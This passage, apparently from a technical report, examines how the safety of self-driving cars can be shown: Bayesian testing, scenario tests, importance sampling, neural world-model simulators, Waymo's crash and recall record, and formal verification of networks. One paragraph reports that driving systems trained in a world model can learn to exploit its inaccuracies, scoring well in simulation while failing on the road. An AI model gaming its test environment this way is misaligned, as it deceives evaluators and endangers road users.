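All these figures assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. No company would freeze its software for seven years, and leaving a known fault in place to protect a statistical argument would be irresponsible.

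Strictly speaking, every update resets $T$ to zero. That is excessive when the update only corrects a spelling on the display, but it is hard to say how much of the earlier evidence should still count after the company retrains the network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN experts list system updates as a topic for the next phase of the rules.

An assessor can use Bayesian methods to keep some of the old evidence. These methods start from a degree of belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and revise it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a small part of a prior and fill in the rest with the least favourable assumptions. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

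Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that its death rate per mile is below a looser limit $p$. In the worst case, all of the remaining doubt sits just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are about

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

Suppose the goal is a failure rate a hundred times lower than the human rate that RAND used. If the assessor starts out 90% confident in this goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

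Most of the saving thus comes from being 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might justify such confidence. That confidence is much harder to justify for an end-to-end network with no backup.

Deaths also greatly increase the mileage this method requires. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the system is 20% better than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion in a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

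To use evidence from an old version to assess an updated one, the assessor also needs a level of confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's actual death rate but has only a comparison for the new one.

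Later work finds similarly modest reductions in testing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has also passed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to about 90%. Confidence then levels off, because more winter driving can't show whether summer is more dangerous. The researchers keep the software fixed in this example, and they leave updates for future work.

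Safety assessments also depend on how much detail the failure records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard. If the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be conservative. The paper also describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with limited operation and expands only as safe driving supports predictions about the next stage. This limits the harm from a wrong prior, although the public still bears some of the risk.

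### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to test chosen situations in simulation or on a track. They might list types of scenario, such as cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out from between parked vehicles, and vary the speeds, distances and lighting. They have full coverage once they have tested every type on the list.

Coverage does not give a failure rate, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain. The probability of failure in a randomly chosen real situation is

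$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i w_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is how often the system fails in scenarios of type $i$, and $w_i$ is that type's share of real driving. A coverage figure contains neither number. Even if the car passes 100 randomly chosen tests of each type, each $\theta_i$ could still be as high as about 3%. Nor does coverage tell developers when they have tested enough, since they can always divide the scenarios more finely.

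Scenario tests are often better than random driving at finding faults, but not always. Suppose a company divides its tests equally among 100 types of scene, and the system fails only in scenes with a pedestrian at dusk. Scenario testing covers those scenes ten times as often as random driving if they make up 0.1% of real driving, but only a tenth as often if they make up 10%. Finding more faults also doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would show up about once in 5,000 years of operation.

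Some scenario tests come with a confidence level. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, design a test like a driving exam, with more cases for harder situations. Their confidence level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in their worked example they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The assumption is reasonable for a braking formula, but much less so for a neural network, which may treat two nearly identical images differently.

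### Making rare events common

Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate with far fewer tests. The tester makes dangerous situations much more common in the simulator than they are in real traffic, then gives each crash less weight to compensate.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ on real roads, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. After $n$ simulated trips, the estimated crash rate is

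$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)} I(x_i)$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if trip $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction $P/q$ is the likelihood ratio. If a situation is a thousand times more common in the simulator than on the road, a crash in it counts for a thousandth.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits her in 1% of these cases. If the car never crashes in any other way, its true crash rate is one in a million trips. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

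Now let the simulator have her step out on half of all trips. Each of these trips gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. In 10,000 trips she steps out about 5,000 times and the car hits her about 50 times, so the estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

This is the right answer, with one five-thousandth of the trips.

Real traffic is harder because a dangerous situation builds up over many small decisions by many road users, and the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous move. Almost nothing happens at most moments, so they discarded those moments from the training data, leaving a high enough share of dangerous ones for the network to learn from. In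 one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the trained traffic needed about 91,000, some 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, and the weights corrected the estimate for this. The researchers could check the result because they had also run 234 million ordinary drives. Across their experiments, they reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also used the method on test tracks, where a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware reacted to virtual traffic.

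This was strong evidence that the reweighting works. They called the method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same answer on average as their ordinary simulation. Whether that answer holds for real roads depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Much of the same team has since used the approach to assess a newer version of Autoware, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 parts of the driving exam. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of the runs. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for, including a replanning error that left the car stuck in a roundabout. Autoware's developers fixed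 that error after the team reported it.

The result is more useful for finding faults than for certification. At 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, this system would crash about every 330 miles in an ordinary simulation, so testers hardly needed to accelerate the test to show that it was unsafe. Certifying a good system would require estimating a crash rate a thousand times lower, or a death rate lower still, and small errors in the simulation would then matter much more.

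### Errors that reweighting can't fix

In the example with the parked vans, the estimate of one crash in a million trips depends on three things the simulator could get wrong.

One input to the simulation is how often a pedestrian steps into the road. If this happens on three trips in 10,000 rather than one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more trips makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Liu and colleagues adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. This is a good match, though the tuning probably accounts for some of it. It also describes traffic among human drivers, who may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

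The estimate also depends on how reliably the car detects a pedestrian. If the network misses her in 5% of real cases but 1% of simulated ones, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Autoware test by leaving out perception and giving the planner the true position of every object. They name the realism of simulated sensor data as one of the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality. So the most thorough accelerated test of a full driving system discussed here didn't measure whether the network would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. An end-to-end system can't be tested this way, because it has no separate perception module to bypass.

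The estimate can also look stable for a long time and be badly wrong if the simulator concentrates on the wrong danger. Suppose an unknown fault makes the car crash once in 100,000 ordinary trips, perhaps because the network fails in low sun on a wet road. This is ten times as common as the crash with the pedestrian. Yet the 5,000 simulated trips on which she doesn't step out have a 95% chance of missing it, in which case the tester would report one crash in a million trips when the true rate is eleven. If the fault did appear once, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate two hundredfold.

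This seems especially important for learned systems, because a network may fail where no human would. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the car under test to decide which moves are dangerous, so their method speeds up testing for such failures little or not at all. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

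If a simulator can't produce a situation, such as a person lying in the road, the estimated failure rate won't account for that situation, however often the car would fail in it.

### Simulators that are neural networks

Developers increasingly use learned world models to try to make simulated sensor data realistic. These neural networks, trained on recorded driving, generate the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's movements. The driving system reacts to the images, the simulator moves the car, and the world model generates the next view.

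This closed loop matters because a small steering error can put the car in a position that the recording never showed. Tests miss such errors if they only compare the planned path with the one a human driver took. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which systems that scored well on recordings didn't reliably do well in the closed loop. The best of 20 learned driving systems succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a system with hand-written rules.

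The generated images are already quite good. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the simulator's version of the same frames. The position it planned to reach after four seconds shifted by a median of 15 centimetres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This is probably close enough for comparing driving systems, but certifying one depends a lot on the other 1%. If the disagreements cluster in dark or cluttered scenes, the simulator is least reliable where the network is most likely to fail. Other road users in this simulator also follow their recorded paths, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the car.

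There is some evidence that simulator results carry over to the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving system in the simulator and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 (presumably negative because a better simulator score goes with fewer problems on the road). But with only six versions, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of this size runs from about 0.1 to 0.98 in strength. Even if a simulator ranks two versions correctly, its estimates of how often they fail may be far off.

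Developers also train driving systems in these simulators. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a single world model used for both training and evaluation, and reports that the company's road testers noticed improvements, but gives no figures. Using the same simulator for both is risky. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that driving systems can learn to exploit a world model's inaccuracies, choosing actions that look ideal in the simulator but fail on the road. A test in the same world model would score those actions highly. An assessor should at least ask for results from a simulator that was not used in training.

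Simulation speed is also a limit. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates four frames a second for seven cameras, using two graphics processors. Even if four frames a second were enough for the driving system, simulating 30 million hours of driving would take 60 million processor-hours. Importance sampling could greatly reduce this, but the tester would need to know how likely each generated scene is in real traffic, which can't be determined just from the images being realistic.

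### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator is credible for a given use if there is good evidence that its errors are small enough for that use. Assessors can compare individual images, the behaviour of simulated traffic, or the final results with their real equivalents. Zhao and colleagues propose checking the results by splitting the difference between the simulated and real failure rates into chance variation in the simulation, chance variation on the road, and the simulator's bias. Running more tests reduces the chance variation but not the bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

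In one example, a car drives 500 scenarios on real roads and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%. The developers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and meets the 95% requirement.

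They then run 50,000 scenarios and get a failure rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The check allowed the simulator's rate to differ from the rate on the road by up to two percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

A tolerance of two percentage points may be acceptable for near misses, but it is useless for deaths. If the real failure rate is one in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures. A simulator that never produces a failure would match that result, and so would one that produces failures at a tenth of the real rate. To check the rate directly to a much tighter tolerance, the developers would need about as much real driving as the simulator was supposed to save them.

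Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality of its physical models and of its development. They leave the method for combining this evidence with test results to future work. They also point out that leaving out a real hazard is a more serious error than simulating a crash that could never happen on the road. The missing hazard could kill someone, while the impossible crash only wastes engineering time.

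Regulators face the same difficulty when they judge a manufacturer's simulation tools. The UN guidance has a section on test environments. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a list of testing questions for the next phase of the UN work, including how to generate evidence for the safety case. Regulators can reasonably accept simulation as evidence that a car handles a known situation, particularly if they repeat some of the runs on a track, but they have much less reason to accept a death rate estimated by simulation.

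## What does the record of driverless fleets show?

Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its published safety data. That is slightly less than the 275 million miles that a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. However, that calculation assumes the software doesn't change, and Waymo's total combines miles driven by successive versions, so it is weaker evidence about deaths than the comparison suggests. Less severe crashes are much more common than fatal ones, and the fleet has driven far enough to provide considerable evidence about them.

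Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars are Level 4 and use neural networks to recognise what is on the road. It had 4,488 cars by November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo needed no federal approval for its service, though California requires state permits. Amazon's Zoox has launched a service in Las Vegas (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*), and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have run driverless taxis in China. Waymo's record is the most informative because other US operators publish little or no mileage data.

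### Crashes per million miles

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for both. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every company that operates automated vehicles, and Waymo supplies its own mileage. The human figures come from police records and official traffic estimates for the same areas.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. Waymo's vehicles had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists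 were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover nearly five times that distance. The table includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and compares Waymo's with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
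| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The 95% reduction in the first row is a rough figure because it is based on only three serious crashes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end. The results for some crash types remain uncertain. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

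An earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, gave similar reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% for the first three rows. The similarity is only partly reassuring, because each new total includes the miles already counted in the previous one.

### An outside count

Waymo researchers led the 2025 study. The best check on it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles.

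Companies had to report much smaller incidents than human drivers do, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. The three researchers therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met or might have met that standard, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

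In two-vehicle rear-end collisions, the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. The study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show much about their safety. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure was based on only two crashes. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

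The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the accounts of its own crashes. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that such accounts can mislead. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written accounts, then checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage location showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text.

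Human readers may do better, but they face the same omissions. Teoh and colleagues found that 16% of the crashes they had excluded as too minor involved the police. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, the researchers left out about 49 that police knew of. Adding them all back would still leave Waymo's rate about 44% below the human rate.

Insurance claims are another check. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles. Waymo reports that property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims 92%. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US association of insurers, still wants credible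 data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently.

These groups aren't entirely separate, either. Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and Swiss Re helped write the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the field's recommendations for such studies. Shared standards make the studies easier to compare, but they could also lead researchers to overlook the same problems.

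### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

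At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counts there were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious injury category if it cannot get the police report in time. The data are now large enough to judge the rates of injuries, airbag deployments and probably serious injuries, but they don't yet establish a lower death rate.

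### Is the comparison fair?

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it without matching the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

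Easier roads could also explain part of the difference. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Its five cities also get little snow. To account for differences in roads, Waymo excludes freeways from the human data and weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

This weighting greatly affects the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area, found 1.27. Waymo's figure includes a correction for crashes that people don't report to the police, but this multiplies it by only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the difference between the dense city and its suburbs.

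A comparison that is deliberately harsh on Waymo shows roughly how much these choices matter. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, including minor injuries that nobody reported to the police. That is still 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49, which is not corrected for unreported crashes or busier streets.

The correction for unreported crashes comes from an NHTSA estimate that police do not learn of 32% of injury crashes. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

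About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS count had nobody inside to injure. Jang found that, among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars probably do exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

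The effect of remote assistance is harder to separate out. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can request information from a person at a remote site. Waymo says an outside audit found that its programme follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous. But crash reports can't show how many crashes remote workers helped to avoid. This doesn't weaken the evidence about the fleet, but it means the record reflects the cars and remote staff together, not the neural network alone. Remote help would come far too late for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, so the low rate of pedestrian injuries is probably due mostly to the cars themselves.

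### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about the incident.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that it had updated its software. By then, the district had started collecting video from its bus cameras. The district eventually reported 19 violations to NHTSA, five of them after Waymo's letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo finished installing a fix on all affected cars on 17 November, CarScoops reports.

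In December, Waymo announced a recall, which in the US can consist entirely of a software update. It covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools.

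The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that by late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. On 6 November 2026, more than a year after the incident in Atlanta, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

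A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a manoeuvre that could kill a child. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the behaviour that led to the recall does not appear in the crash rates. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

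Human drivers in Austin have also passed stopped buses thousands of times, so Waymo's cars may not do it more often per mile. But unlike one person's bad driving, a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. If the fault is in a learned component, engineers also have to rely on tests to tell whether an update has removed it. The violations after the update suggest that Waymo's tests missed something.

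### Trouble on the freeway

Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

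Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. The ban is consistent with the 95% reduction in serious crashes, which Waymo measured on city streets, but it shows that a safety record from one part of the ODD may be weak evidence about another part.

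### Fleets that publish less

Cruise, which General Motors owned, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared the two companies' early crash rates. The 2024 study covered about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Waymo's crash rate was below the benchmark for human drivers, while Cruise's was well above it under both its pilot and deployment permits. In October 2023, Cruise ended driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies had permission to operate, so permission alone was little help in judging which fleet was safer.

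For most other operators, even this comparison is impossible. Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), but one crash without a mileage figure is not enough to calculate a crash rate.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents across the whole US industry fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, which would lower the count even if the cars drove as before. The estimate of total mileage also relies partly on Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if the other companies crash as often per mile as Waymo does.

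Jang compares the mix of crash types across all US operators, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This helps explain how the cars crash, but it can't show that a fleet is safe, since a company could double its crashes of every type without changing the mix. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that the present data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

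### Permission came first

Waymo drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public. At Waymo's current benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had less than a 1% chance of a serious crash over that distance. A regulator would have learned almost nothing about serious injuries from even a perfect record that year. The first study with enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries used data up to January 2025. The record therefore can't have been a condition for the first deployment, although a regulator could use it to decide whether a fleet may grow.

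On the surface streets of five cities, Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers there. This record covers only the software versions used so far, with remote staff available. It gives some reason to expect the same of the next version or the next city, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. The record also does not establish an upper limit on how often the network misses a pedestrian.

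Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough through internal tests and a safety case. It uses these crash statistics only afterwards, to check whether the decision was sound.

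## Can a bound be proved for the neural network itself?

Road tests and simulations count a driving system's failures without examining its internal workings. But anyone who has a copy of a trained network can analyse it mathematically, because it is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple switches. If such an analysis could show that the network almost never misses a pedestrian, Premise 2 would be false and the 30 million hours of driving would be unnecessary.

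Researchers have tried to prove a bound in three ways. Formal verification proves a property of the network by calculation. A perception contract sets how much error the network is allowed, and researchers then prove that the controller can tolerate that error. Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one.

### Proving that small changes don't matter

The property that verification tools most often check is local robustness. A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ changes its answer. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel:

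$$\text{if } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } f(x) = f(x_0).$$

There are too many possible altered images to check each one. If each pixel of a 30 × 30 greyscale image can change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, there are more than $10^{600}$ variants. Interval bound propagation avoids checking them individually by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

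Take a toy network with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

The network reports a pedestrian when $y$ is positive. For the image $(0.6,\, 0.4)$, the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, so $y = 0.3$ and it reports one.

If each pixel can vary by up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in either direction, $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.45. The first neuron's value then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second's between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. Because this is positive, the network classifies every image in the range as containing a pedestrian.

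With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same calculation gives a lowest output of $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so it fails to prove that the network is robust here, although it is. The calculation combined the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires a dark first pixel, with the highest value of $h_2$, which requires a bright one, and no image has both. Better tools track how each neuron depends on the pixels. In this range neither sum falls below zero, so $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.5 = 2x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.1.

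At $\varepsilon = 0.14$, the second neuron is on for some images and off for others, so a tool can split the problem into those two cases. $y$ is at least 0.02 where the neuron is on and at least 0.22 where it is off, so the property holds again. At $\varepsilon = 0.16$, the property fails because the image $(0.6,\, 0.24)$ gives $y = -0.02$.

Verification takes so much computation because of splitting. Fifty undecided neurons can produce $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion, and real networks have far more than 50 neurons. Solver-based tools write the whole network as equations and on/off choices, then have a general-purpose solver search for a violation. This gives exact answers but is slow for large networks. Bound-propagation tools quickly calculate approximate bounds on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are inconclusive.

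### What the tools can settle

An annual competition measures the tools' progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best performers all combine bound propagation with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are its results on the questions closest to driving, with an aircraft system for comparison:

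| Network | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign reader, up to 64 × 64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of networks. The tool had to prove that, after any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object. It proved this for 66 of 72 images, which is impressive, but a network that detects lane markings may take images with 48 times as many pixels.

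Two of the three traffic sign networks read over 95% of German test signs correctly, yet the tool could not prove robustness for any image, and in most cases it found a small change that altered the answer. High accuracy on a test set is evidently weak evidence of local robustness.

The size of the network isn't always the obstacle. The winner answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them involved changing only a single pixel. In another benchmark, on indoor scenes, it proved 93 of 100 cases in which the camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

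Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small photographs that was right 83.5% of the time, and provably right for 66.0% of images when every pixel could change by 2 steps out of 255. A version trained for changes of 8 steps was right 57.2% of the time, and provably right for 35.5% of images. A detector that misclassifies roughly four in ten images is too inaccurate to use in a car, however good its proofs are.

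The verifiers contain bugs too. One entrant gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, while the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months mostly by directing an AI coding assistant, gave none. Rounding also complicates the results. The winner proved 34 of the 50 cruise-control properties and the runner-up found violations in 17, so they disagreed about at least one. The rules accept counterexamples that fall just short of a violation, because a network's output can depend slightly on the order of the sums. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

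### The specification problem

Suppose a tool proves that the network gives the same answer for every image within two brightness steps of a photograph of the woman in the dark coat. The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the network missed her in the photograph, it will miss her in all of those images too.

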